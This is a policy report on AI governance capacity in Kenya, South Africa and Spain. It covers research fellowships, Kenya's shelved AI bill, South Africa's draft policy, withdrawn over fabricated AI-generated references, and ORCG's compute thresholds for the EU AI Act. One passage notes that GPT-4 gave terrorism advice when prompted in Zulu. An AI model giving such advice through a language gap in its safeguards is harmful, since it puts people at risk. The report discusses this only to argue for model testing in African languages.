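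The ILINA Program's research topics have shifted towards African policymaking. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* concentrated on catastrophic and existential risk, including how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about it. Applicants could also study how those governments might influence AI development elsewhere. Leicht criticises this approach, and Oladimeji found Nigerian officials slow to respond to it. A year later, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* put African AI policymaking first among seven areas. The second was how countries that borrow from EU law should adapt it to their own capacity. The other five were whistleblowers, misuse tests, AI agents, threats specific to the Global South, and the fit between AI and existing legal doctrine.

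ILINA's money comes from abroad. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $369,000 for it from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, through a charity in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended another $294,000 to Abungu for a research fellowship for students from English-speaking Africa. The grant page does not name ILINA, but the description fits. The two recommendations total $663,000, compared with Ford's $200,000 over three years for CIPIT. Neither funder gives the number of fellows, so the cost per trained researcher is unknown.

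The 2024 announcement names three places fellows went after the program: a research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance; the AI Futures Fellowship, where Abungu is an adviser; and a training programme in animal advocacy. All three are further training, and none is a post in a Kenyan ministry or university. The appeal on Manifund adds that alumni have joined leading AI governance organisations. Neither text gives the number of alumni or how many left Kenya. Some people stayed with the program, including Grace Chege, who appeared as a junior research scholar at ILINA on the panel of Brookings' February 2025 webinar, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*.

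Kenya does not necessarily lose researchers who train abroad. Abungu studied at Harvard and Cambridge and still teaches in Nairobi. But without knowing how many came back or kept working on Kenyan questions, it is hard to assess ILINA as an investment in Kenya.

### Training without a budget

AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, taught introductory courses in 2025 without a grant, and its founders paid for everything themselves. Its funding appeal on Manifund reports more than 150 applications. The group accepted 40 learners in four cohorts, and 22 earned certificates in technical AI safety or AI governance. The learners came from Kenya and several neighbouring countries, and some facilitators joined from Nigeria and Sudan.

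The group turned applicants away because it had too few volunteers to teach them. The lack of capacity hurt most after the courses ended, when learners needed help to become researchers. Several had started promising research projects, but nobody had the time to supervise them or the money to get them published, so the projects joined a backlog. Volunteers can run an evening class more easily than they can mentor a researcher for six months.

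It asked for between $500 and $5,000. The smaller sum would pay for communication tools and administration, and the larger would also cover the backlog, small research grants and some workshops. The founders wrote that the group might become inactive without money. The larger sum, which equals the stipend of one ILINA fellow in 2026, could fund the unfinished projects, but it would not pay anyone's salary, and the founders would need more money a few months later.

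The 22 certificates are limited evidence of success, because the appeal does not report what the graduates did next and 18 of the 40 learners did not finish. Still, the number of applicants suggests that a lack of interest among young East Africans is not holding the field back.

### The envoy and the network

No one has shown that either organisation contributed much to the government's first step. In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo special envoy on technology, a post that no other African country had, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. The UN secretary-general had already put Thigo on the 39-member advisory body that later wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*, in October 2023. Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance and admires Kenya's approach, credits the envoy's office and mentions no Kenyan research group.

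In November 2024 Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the only African country among nine states and the EU. Thigo represented it at the first meeting, in San Francisco. The delegates spent two days on synthetic content, the testing of large models and the assessment of risks from advanced AI, subjects on which a delegation could use technical researchers. Mabonga names Thigo but no researchers in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, a report for the state news agency. The United States hosted the meeting and chaired the network, so foreign diplomacy probably mattered more to Kenya's membership than anything that happened at Strathmore.

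A paper published the following May suggests some distance between the diplomats and the researchers. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) complained that Africa was excluded from discussions at the network, although Kenya had by then been a member for six months. The complaint may have been that one member cannot represent a continent, which would be fair. But if ILINA's coordinator had helped to prepare Kenya's participation, the paper would probably have mentioned it.

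The Brookings paper mainly argues that African countries should pool their expertise, including their means of testing models. These tests matter in Africa because safeguards work less well in African languages. GPT-4, for example, gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote to it in Zulu. The authors note that national AI governance plans commonly take a year or two, sometimes more, and doubt that most countries can respond fast enough alone.

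They therefore want the Africa AI Council to convene a working group of existing experts immediately. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, initiated the council, and leaders endorsed it in Kigali in April 2025. A permanent regional task force, somewhat like the African AI safety institute that others have proposed, would follow the working group. The task force would test models, produce research for governments and help countries set up their own units.

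The plan makes good use of scarce experts, who could start almost immediately. However, the council had not published an agenda, and the paper predicted that it would avoid heavy regulation. The paper also suggested building on existing hubs and named ILINA as one of three, but it identified Abungu only as a Cambridge doctoral student. A regional team could test a model for twenty governments at once, but it would be less help to a Kenyan senator drafting a bill, who needs someone familiar with Kenyan law.

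### Who shaped the strategy

The strategy is the step that local researchers most plausibly influenced. The government consulted on it for almost a year, and CIPIT had published its report on African AI and its advice to policymakers a year before the consultation began. CIPIT says it played a "significant role" in the strategy's development but does not specify what it did, which could be anything from drafting a chapter to attending a workshop. It also has reason to overstate its influence, since it is describing itself to potential partners and funders.

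Some Kenyan technology policy specialists thought the strategy was premature and shaped by the EU's risk-based model, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. Kenya's strategy also follows the African Union's continental strategy, which was adopted during the consultation.

Kenya would almost certainly have produced an AI strategy without CIPIT, since dozens of governments were writing one and Ruto had made technology a diplomatic priority. If CIPIT made a difference, it was to the strategy's contents. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* summarises the strategy as calling for a policy on AI and emerging technologies, light regulation and supervised trials, followed by an act of parliament "as AI matures in Kenya". That order had consequences later, but nobody has published evidence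 of who argued for it.

### A bill with European parts

Senator Karen Nyamu proposed an Artificial Intelligence Bill without waiting for the policy. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* reports that the High Court had issued an order on 6 February, after a petitioner argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The case added pressure, but the bill came out only thirteen days after the order, which is very little time to write a bill of this scope, so drafting had probably begun earlier. Worry about deepfakes in future elections was another motive.

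The bill would create an AI commissioner with power to classify systems, audit them and investigate complaints. Providers of high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on human rights before deployment, keep records for at least five years and ensure human oversight. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that later regulations would set much of the detail, including which systems count as high-risk. Had the bill passed, those regulations would have given Kenyan specialists a second opportunity to influence the rules.

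One of the bill's stated aims was to align with global standards, including the EU AI Act, according to The Standard's *Senator Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. Onunga, a lecturer at Turkana University College in northern Kenya, tried to establish how much the bill borrowed from the EU law. Onunga distinguishes transplantation, in which a country adopts a foreign law's structure, definitions and compliance mechanisms with little change, from localisation, in which it keeps the principles but adapts the duties and institutions to its own conditions.

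Onunga read the EU act and Kenya's data protection law, strategy and bill, and compared all but the data protection law on nine points, such as risk classification, human oversight and data governance. Onunga also assessed how well the Kenyan texts suited Kenyan conditions, and devised a framework for this based on the premise that global norms need adapting to each country.

The bill borrows most clearly from the EU in how it classifies AI systems. Section 25 uses the same four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Onunga found that the bill adapts the duties for high-risk systems more to Kenya. The EU requires developers to show conformity before sale and to run a quality management system, while the Kenyan bill emphasises human rights assessments, five-year logs and audits by the commissioner.

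This probably understates the EU act's influence. The act has its own fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before using certain high-risk systems. It also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), which Onunga lists among the Kenyan adaptations. The study presents automated credit scoring as a distinctively Kenyan concern, although it notes elsewhere that the EU also treats creditworthiness assessment as high-risk.

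The method cannot settle such cases, because one reader compared the documents by theme, without measuring shared wording or interviewing the drafters. Two laws can contain similar duties because one was copied from the other, both were copied from a third, or the duty is an obvious one. The finding about the four tiers is still convincing, since few drafters would independently arrive at the same four categories with the same names.

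Onunga's most useful observation is that the EU's checks before sale require qualified auditors, testing facilities and well-funded regulators, and Kenya is short of all three. Replacing those checks with audits by a commissioner would not solve this, because the commissioner would need auditors too. Onunga still supports the new office and suggests it start with digital finance, health care and public services. Critics preferred to rely on the existing regulators for data protection, communications and competition.

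### The committee says no

The public had until 5 May to send comments, which *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026) called a short period. Kenyan organisations were still able to respond. Onunga cites commentary by lawyers and a memorandum from KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, about vague definitions and the overlap between the commissioner and existing regulators.

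ILINA trains people on an academic schedule, which was a poor fit for this. Its 2026 fellows were midway through their seminar when comments closed and did not begin their projects until August. Earlier fellows could have contributed, and some may have done so privately. But because a legislature gives a few weeks' notice, a country that wants usable advice needs people in permanent jobs who can put other work aside.

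Meanwhile, on 30 June, the cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to coordinate the ministries, and in July the government published a draft policy. The draft proposed a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the technology ministry, and left much of the implementation to regulators and counties. In its analysis of the new standing committee, CIPIT welcomes it but warns that the strategy, policy and bill might not fit together. The analysis reads as outside commentary, and CIPIT does not claim any part in the decision to create the committee.

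In a report of 7 October, the Senate's technology committee recommended against proceeding with the bill. Accounts emphasise different reasons, though the committee may well have held both. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, emphasises the penalties (fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, and prison terms of up to two years) and compliance duties that small Kenyan companies could not afford. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, emphasises the committee's view that legislation should wait for a national policy.

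Borrowing from foreign law explains only part of this failure. The compliance duties resemble those in the EU act, which imposes fines rather than prison terms. The Kenyan drafters added the criminal penalties for deepfakes.

The objection about timing matches what Kenyan analysts had been saying. Onunga warned that a premature law could entrench institutions before the policy behind them was settled. The strategy in effect gave the same warning by placing the policy before the act. If CIPIT helped to put that sequence into the strategy, its work may have given the committee a reason to stop a weak bill, which would be a real achievement, though an almost invisible one. But the committee may have listened mainly to companies worried about costs, and might have rejected the bill anyway.

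The bill is still formally pending. Whitehead reports that the Senate listed it for a second reading on 26 November and had published no outcome by 1 December, and that there is a court deadline of 13 May 2027. The policy remains a draft. Research could therefore influence Kenya's rules for much longer than the few weeks allowed for comments. Any ILINA fellows who took up the 2026 topic on adapting EU law were due to finish their projects in November, while the Senate was considering a bill that borrowed from that law.

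## South Africa: new training programmes and a withdrawn national policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a national AI policy, but the minister responsible withdrew it 16 days after publication because its reference list included articles that did not exist. This happened even though the country had AI researchers at several universities, two think tanks that study AI policy and a young organisation that trained newcomers in AI safety.

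### The institutions and their funders

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, heads an AI research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. The institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026). Vukosi Marivate directs an institute for data science and AI at the University of Pretoria, and the University of Cape Town (UCT) has an AI Initiative. The national science academy, ASSAf (2026), has held discussions on AI since 2024 and set up an AI steering committee.

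The two think tanks are closer to policy. Research ICT Africa studies how African countries govern digital technology. Its researchers Timcke, Schroeder and Haller argued in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that the government's AI plans needed clearer implementation steps. The Global Center on AI Governance produces the Global Index on Responsible AI.

The Global Center is also a partner in the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which UCT leads. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund the hub, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. It opened in September 2025, alongside G20 ministerial meetings, as fundsforNGOs' *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa's AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub* (2025) reports. The hub's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours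 students, four master's students and one doctoral student, as well as toolkits and technical help for policymakers. An honours degree in South Africa is a one-year postgraduate course, so three-quarters of these students will need a job or a place on another course within a year. The government published its draft policy about six months after the hub opened, too soon for the hub to have trained anyone who could have improved it.

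Some researchers want a larger, continent-wide institution. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper, proposes an African AI safety institute as part of a five-point plan that also includes an annual African Union forum and early warning systems in more than 25 African languages. An evening in Cape Town to read and discuss the paper, announced on Luma as *Reading Group & Discussion*, is a small sign of a research community forming. According to the announcement, the paper found concrete AI safety activity in only 26.8% of African states. No whole number of the African Union's 55 members comes to 26.8%, so the survey must have covered a different set of countries.

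### AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Town fellowship

AI Safety South Africa, which hosted that evening, began as AI Safety Cape Town, a volunteer effort whose pilot course used a standard introductory curriculum in AI safety. Leo Hyams, who runs the organisation, reported in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course* that 76 participants completed the course with the help of 18 volunteer facilitators. Hyams then asked donors on Manifund for $220 per facilitator as a belated thank-you. The request came to $3,960, or about $52 for each participant who finished, but nobody donated.

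The organisation has since found larger funders. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* records grants of $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the British government's AI Security Institute. It also mentions two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. AI Safety South Africa's application form for mid-2025 lists 12-week courses in AI governance and in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Students could attend online or in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg or Pretoria. There was also a shorter course on the economic effects of AI.

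Its most ambitious programme has been the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict, for example when software agents negotiate for different owners. The fellowship brought ten fellows to Cape Town for three months and cost about $20,500 per fellow. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and research oversight, while AI Safety South Africa ran the programme with UCT's AI Initiative and Principles of Intelligence, whose own fellowship served as a model. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, Hyams credits the fellowship with "phenomenal outcomes", but this is an organiser's assessment, made as the programme ended.

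The fellowship cost about $205,000 in total. At Koskinen's figure of $60,000 for a mid-career researcher in Japan, that would pay three people for a year and a fourth for five months. But a fellowship is meant to find out who is good at research before anyone offers them a job, which this comparison leaves out. Fellows who do well still need an employer afterwards, and AI Safety South Africa does not have the budget to hire ten people.

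The fellowship was also not designed to produce policy advice. The achievements listed in the Manifund appeal include a software engineering job at BlueDot Impact, a fellowship on a technical research programme and papers at major AI conferences, but the appeal mentions no jobs in South African ministries. AI Safety South Africa does have some interest in policy. The programme for its *Community Update & Lightning Talks* at the end of 2025, which fifteen people attended, included a talk on which parts of the EU AI Act South Africa should borrow.

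### What participants' answers can show

South African students have also attended Condor Camp, the project that began in Brazil. Its organisers surveyed participants before and after the camp about their career intentions and the barriers they perceived, and tracked the university groups that participants founded.

Surveys like this are useful to camp organisers. If most participants name money as the main barrier, another lecture on alignment will not help them much. If participants report no change at all in their intentions, the camp has probably failed, because the organisers have good reason to find a change and the participants to report one.

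An increase is much harder to interpret. Students who apply to an AI safety camp are already becoming interested in the subject, and some would have become more interested over the same months without attending. Participants who have just spent time with generous hosts may also say what those hosts want to hear. And many students never enter the career they intend to.

Surveying only the students who attend a camp can overstate its effect. Suppose 20 students attend, and the number who intend to work on AI safety rises from eight to 14. If the number rises from eight to 11 over the same period among 20 similar applicants who did not get a place, the camp's effect is three people, not six. If a third of those three follow through, the camp has produced one career. Organisers could estimate the effect on intentions at little cost by sending the same questions to applicants who narrowly missed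 a place, and the effect on careers by asking both groups again two years later.

The number of university groups founded is better evidence, because an outsider can check whether a group exists. But organisers tend to count groups when they start, and student groups often end when the founder graduates. Even a group that lasts might have started without the camp, if its founder was already likely to start one.

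### The framework and the draft

The government began work on AI policy before most of these programmes started. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies adopted a policy framework in August 2024, invited comments in October and began processing them at the end of November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *South Africa Department of Communications and Digital Technologies withdrew Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In early 2026 the department briefed Parliament on the policy that would follow the framework. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) lists capacity and talent development among the policy's five pillars.

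Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The minister, Solly Malatsi, published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies was already behind the timetable in its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which had the final policy ready in the 2025/26 financial year. That year ended nine days before Malatsi signed the notice inviting comments on the draft.

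The 86-page document proposed seven new institutions:

- a national AI commission
- an ethics board
- a regulatory authority
- an ombudsperson for people who want to challenge automated decisions
- an insurance "superfund", modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, to compensate people harmed by AI
- a monitoring centre for public services
- a national AI safety institute

The department describes the safety institute in two sentences, which give it the tasks of advancing the science of AI safety with similar bodies abroad and issuing guidelines. A proposal with a budget, a staffing plan and a legal basis would have been useful, and the comment period was a good time to submit one. Other parts of the plan were also unfinished. The regulatory authority in one section is called a "regulatory council" in the next. Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher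 education internationalisation*, points out that the draft gave no role to the department of higher education, although much of the draft concerned training.

The department's own officials wrote the policy. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports, citing the newspaper Rapport, that the later investigation focused on the department's head of AI policy and a deputy director-general, but the department did not confirm the names. Both had worked there for years. According to The Next Web, the head of AI policy had earlier called the policymaking "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough".

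The officials based the draft on the 2024 framework, 32 outside submissions about it and discussions within government, and they described the process as consultative and evidence-based. The reference list names 28 of the submissions. At least nine came from companies or business associations, including Microsoft, Huawei and the Banking Association of South Africa. Others came from ASSAf, the Centre for AI Research and a child law centre at the University of Pretoria. The list does not include Research ICT Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance or AI Safety South Africa. They may still have contributed, since four submissions are unlisted and officials could have met people without recording it there.

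Nobody outside government can tell how much this advice mattered without reading the submissions. Tyronne McCrindle, director of Article One, a South African group that promotes public participation in government, asked the minister for copies to see how much influence companies had.

### Six references that did not exist

McCrindle had first written to the minister to ask for more time to comment. Days later, somebody told McCrindle that one of the journals in the reference list was fictitious. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle describes checking the list, finding six sources that looked fabricated, and telling the minister about them after the minister's office declined to promise an extension. The letter was dated 24 April.

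News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) made the problem public. Its reporters checked all 67 references and concluded that at least six were made up. They found no trace of an "AI Policy Journal". Editors at the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* confirmed that they had never published the articles attributed to them, and the editor of *AI & Society* could not find one attributed to that journal. Officials had most likely used an AI tool that invented plausible sources, an error known as hallucination.

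The department first said the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect its substance. But on 26 April Malatsi said the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, and withdrew it. The department suspended two officials a few days later. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the formal notice followed on 12 June.

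The fake references were concentrated among the journal articles about the ethics or governance of AI in South Africa or in Africa generally. The list contains only seven of these, and News24 named five as fictitious. Most of the other academic entries are about machine learning. Some of those are real but odd choices, such as a paper on predicting Nepalese share prices that the department cited in its explanation of machine learning. The department therefore cited fictitious sources where it most needed local researchers' work, although at least one think tank in the country could have supplied real ones.

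### Was the expertise missing?

Finding the mistake took no special knowledge of AI. McCrindle runs a civic organisation, and Johan Fourie, who helped News24, is an economic historian at Stellenbosch University. Fourie looked up three of the citations and could not find them. A junior official with library access could have done the same before the draft went to Cabinet.

TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that, in the same week, the department of home affairs suspended two officials over invented references in a policy on citizenship, immigration and refugees. Cabinet had approved that policy too, and iAfrica reports that it contained more than 100 fabricated references. South Africa has had officials and scholars working on immigration for generations. Together, the two cases suggest that the immediate cause was careless drafting and missing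 checks, which training more AI governance researchers would not by itself have fixed.

However, Rendani Mbuvha, a statistician at Wits, argued that policymakers need training in what AI can and cannot do (The Citizen, *AI policy collapse forces reset Malatsi calls expert panel*). An official who knew how often language models invent sources would probably have checked them. Malatsi, the minister, has said that his office gave the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*), but by his own account that feedback did not cover the bibliography, as the title of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, indicates. People who worked on AI governance every day would have been more likely to notice the invented sources, because they would have wondered why they had never heard of the *AI Policy Journal*.

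South Africa had the expertise outside the department, and some of it reached the officials, but nobody with that expertise seems to have reviewed the finished text before Cabinet saw it. Paying two outside researchers to review it for a week would have cost very little. ASSAf has since asked for independent expert scrutiny of policy that officials prepare with AI, and for disclosure of how they used it. Both measures are cheap and can be carried out without a new institution.

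The draft also had weaknesses beyond its references. After it appeared, ASSAf's steering committee had asked for more conceptual clarity and analytical coherence. Malatsi told MPs in May that the substance had not been widely contested, but there had been only 16 days to contest its 86 pages, and most people who planned to comment by June would not have finished.

### An unpaid panel

Malatsi announced a panel of seven experts in May, within weeks of the withdrawal. Rosman chairs it, and the other members are Marivate; Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and UCT; Heather Irvine, a competition lawyer; Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission; Jabu Mtsweni, who heads cyber security research at the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research; and Lufuno Tshikalange, a data privacy lawyer. Rosman told MyBroadband that the minister had handpicked them.

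The panel advises on the revised policy but does not write it. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes its tasks. Members assess the withdrawn draft against its evidence and the government's stated priorities, identify sections to revise or remove, recommend real publications to replace the fictitious ones, and answer questions from the minister. Once the department has redrafted the policy, they give a final opinion on whether the new text reflects their advice. This gives them far more influence than a written submission would, though the department can still ignore their advice.

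The panel's members are not paid for this work. The department's budget for 2026/27 is R2.55 billion, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*, but the department pays only for the panel's travel and venues. The members can work for free because universities, law firms and a think tank already pay their salaries. Earlier investment in research jobs made this possible, and a country without such jobs could not have put together a similar panel in a month.

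However, the benefit went to older institutions. Gillwald is the only panel member from an organisation that mainly studies digital policy. No member comes from AI Safety South Africa or the Global Center on AI Governance. One member is linked to UCT, as is the African Hub, but the hub was too new to explain her selection. The discovery, the withdrawal and the choice of panel would very probably have been the same without the recent training programmes. They have therefore had almost no effect on this policy so far, as one would expect when they are new and mostly train technical researchers.

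### A second chance to influence the policy

The withdrawal postponed the main policy decisions. In May the department planned to take the new draft to Cabinet in November and publish it for comment in January 2027, but by October that schedule had slipped. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reports that a government team working from the panel's advisory notes had until 30 November to give the minister a text. Cabinet is now due to consider it by March 2027, and the public will see it only after Cabinet approves it for comment. By early December the department had not published a new draft.

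Groups that missed the first consultation therefore have almost an extra year to prepare, but it is less certain how much they can still change. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, the law firm Fasken notes that the 2024 framework remains in place and expects the general direction to stay the same. The panel also has to work within the department's priorities. An outside group could plausibly supply a proper design for the safety institute, or evidence that the country cannot afford seven new bodies, but it would struggle to persuade the government to start from a different approach.

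Until the second consultation opens, access depends largely on whom the minister and the panel already know. Research ICT Africa has a member on the panel, while a younger group with a better proposal would need to persuade one of seven busy people to read it. The African Hub will be 18 months old when Cabinet is due to decide. If it needs the three-year lead time used in the earlier worked example, it would be ready in September 2028, perhaps in time for the regulations that follow the policy.

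Parliament may offer another route into policymaking. On 17 November officials were supposed to brief the communications committee on the redraft, but the deputy director-general who attended said she had no mandate to do so, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. At the same meeting the committee's researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed a dedicated AI act. It would ban practices that threaten constitutional rights, regulate other uses according to risk, and rely on a forum of existing regulators instead of the new authority proposed in the withdrawn draft. Developers of high-impact systems would have to submit to independent audits and show how their systems reached an output.

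MPs liked the research but doubted that anyone could realistically audit a complex AI system. One also questioned a requirement for technical reproducibility that he said no other country imposes. The technical researchers in Cape Town are well placed to answer these questions, and they can still help shape Xulu's proposal because the committee has not adopted it.

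## Spain: a new group with proposals ready for the EU AI Act negotiations

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, or ORCG), a small non-profit, started work in February 2023 and had draft clauses for the EU AI Act ready by October. It hired a handful of staff to write proposals, whereas the Kenyan and South African programmes mainly trained people, often too late for their governments' first drafts. Spain chaired the talks among EU governments from July to December 2023, which gave a group with Spanish contacts an unusual chance to be heard. ORCG has since said that lawmakers adopted several of its proposals, but this is hard to check because much larger organisations were asking for similar things.

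### A window with a known date

Member governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency passes to a different country every six months. The governments set the order years ahead, and in 2016 they gave Spain the second half of 2023. The presiding country chairs the working groups, drafts compromise texts and represents the Council in trilogues, the closed meetings where the Council negotiates the final text of a law with the European Parliament and the Commission. It gets no extra votes and needs the other governments' backing. But for six months its officials have to produce workable wording for whatever laws are under negotiation, including on subjects that are new to them.

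Many of the policy windows Kingdon described open without notice, but a presidency starts and ends on known dates, so a funder can plan backwards from them. The funder can't tell from those dates which laws will be ready for a decision. A team that needed three years to prepare for Spain's presidency would have had to start in mid-2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The end date also puts pressure on everyone involved. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December 'trilogue'* noted that the 6 December meeting might be the last chance for a deal under Spain's presidency.

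ORCG did not plan for the presidency at first. Its founders had been working with Spanish officials on disaster planning since 2021, as described in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* (Sevilla, 2021). The team's launch announcement, *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2023), put food supplies in a nuclear winter first and listed pandemics and AI as later priorities. Its AI work was to focus on a sandbox in which Spain would try out the Act's rules on companies before they applied. The group turned to the negotiations later that year.

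The group almost ran out of money before it could publish its position paper on the AI Act, which is dated October 2023. The founders had wanted $733,000 for that year, but in March the team had enough for three months, all of it meant for the food project. That summer the group, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, reported that its main fundraising had failed, that private donors were keeping it open, and that it would have to pause by the end of September. It asked for $87,000 to cover the whole organisation for the next six months, or $14,500 a month.

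Eight months is a very short lead time, and the team's background explains much of it. Co-founder Jaime Sevilla also directed Epoch, a research group that estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, and ORCG's papers rely on Epoch's data. Guillem Bas, who wrote most of the papers, joined as an intern but already had a master's degree in security and technology and think tank experience. The lead time was closer to two years if counted from the founders' first project in 2021.

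### From a report to draft clauses

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales released its first AI publication, *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España*, in June 2023. Most of the report's nine recommendations were aimed at the sandbox. One was that authorities should treat the computing power used in training as a sign of how capable a system is, and send the most advanced systems to outside auditors. In September Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist in the European Parliament, wrote a prologue for the report. This shows that the group could reach a lawmaker, though in the prologue he called education in AI the cornerstone of Europe's democratic future and did not discuss computing power.

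By then the main dispute in Brussels was about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament's draft placed duties on everyone who developed such a model. Critics found the duties too vague to restrain the most capable models and too heavy for small companies. A tiered approach could address both complaints by reserving the strictest rules for a few of the most capable models.

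*RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) makes six recommendations along these lines. The first page gives wording for each that negotiators could paste into the law, and the remaining pages justify it. An official could have proposed this wording with little further work, but would still have had to persuade 26 other governments and the Parliament.

*The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024) is a more academic assessment of the Parliament's draft, comparing it with policies that researchers had recommended for frontier models. The paper found that the draft laid a basis for developers to report large training runs but did not clearly require it. The testing provisions were appropriate but so loosely worded that they risked becoming recommendations. The draft also lacked important requirements for controlling a model after release. The paper appeared in a journal after negotiators had reached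 their deal, so its findings could have helped them only through the position paper or private conversations.

### Counting operations

Bas proposed defining the law's top tier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* describes two ways to estimate training compute. An auditor who knows the model's design can multiply the operations in one pass through the network by the number of passes. Otherwise, the auditor can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach (usually 30% to 40%) and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 35% of peak for 90 days, would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

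Compute is a practical measure for regulators because it correlates strongly with performance, auditors can compare a developer's figure with budgets and logs, and only a few companies sell or rent out enough chips for the largest runs. Bas was more optimistic about checking these figures than Reuel, Soder and colleagues were a year later.

The measure also becomes outdated quickly. Bas cites research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP after 17 to 43 months. Some specialised systems, such as models for drug discovery, can be dangerous with far less compute. Bas therefore wanted the law to contain a general definition and no number, with the Commission setting and revising the threshold.

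Bas suggested a starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which about ten existing models exceeded. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered around twenty more, including the open-source model BLOOM, whose developers probably could not have afforded to comply.

The final Act has a top tier too, for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It resembles ORCG's proposals in outline and differs in several details:

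| Subject | ORCG's proposal | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP to start with, set outside the law | 10^25 FLOP, written into the law, though the Commission can change it |
| Model evaluations | Independent experts must carry them out | Developers must evaluate models but may do it themselves |
| Risk management | Developers assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Developers assess and mitigate systemic risks |
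| After release | Developers keep logs, watch for misuse and prepare emergency plans | Developers track and report serious incidents |
| AI Office | An independent body with its own legal personality | Part of the European Commission |
| Open-source models | No exemption for frontier models | No exemption for models with systemic risk |

The difference in thresholds is substantial. Of nine models above 10^24 FLOP that Bas listed in late 2023, only GPT-4 exceeded 10^25. The training run in the example above would have fallen under ORCG's proposal but not under the Act's presumption.

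### Did ORCG influence the Act?

ORCG writes in *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* that it is pleased to have "contributed with information" to the formula that ties a developer's duties to criteria such as compute. It makes a stronger claim in its theory of change, that legislators adopted various proposals it had formulated. Neither text names an official who used ORCG's work or a passage that changed because of it.

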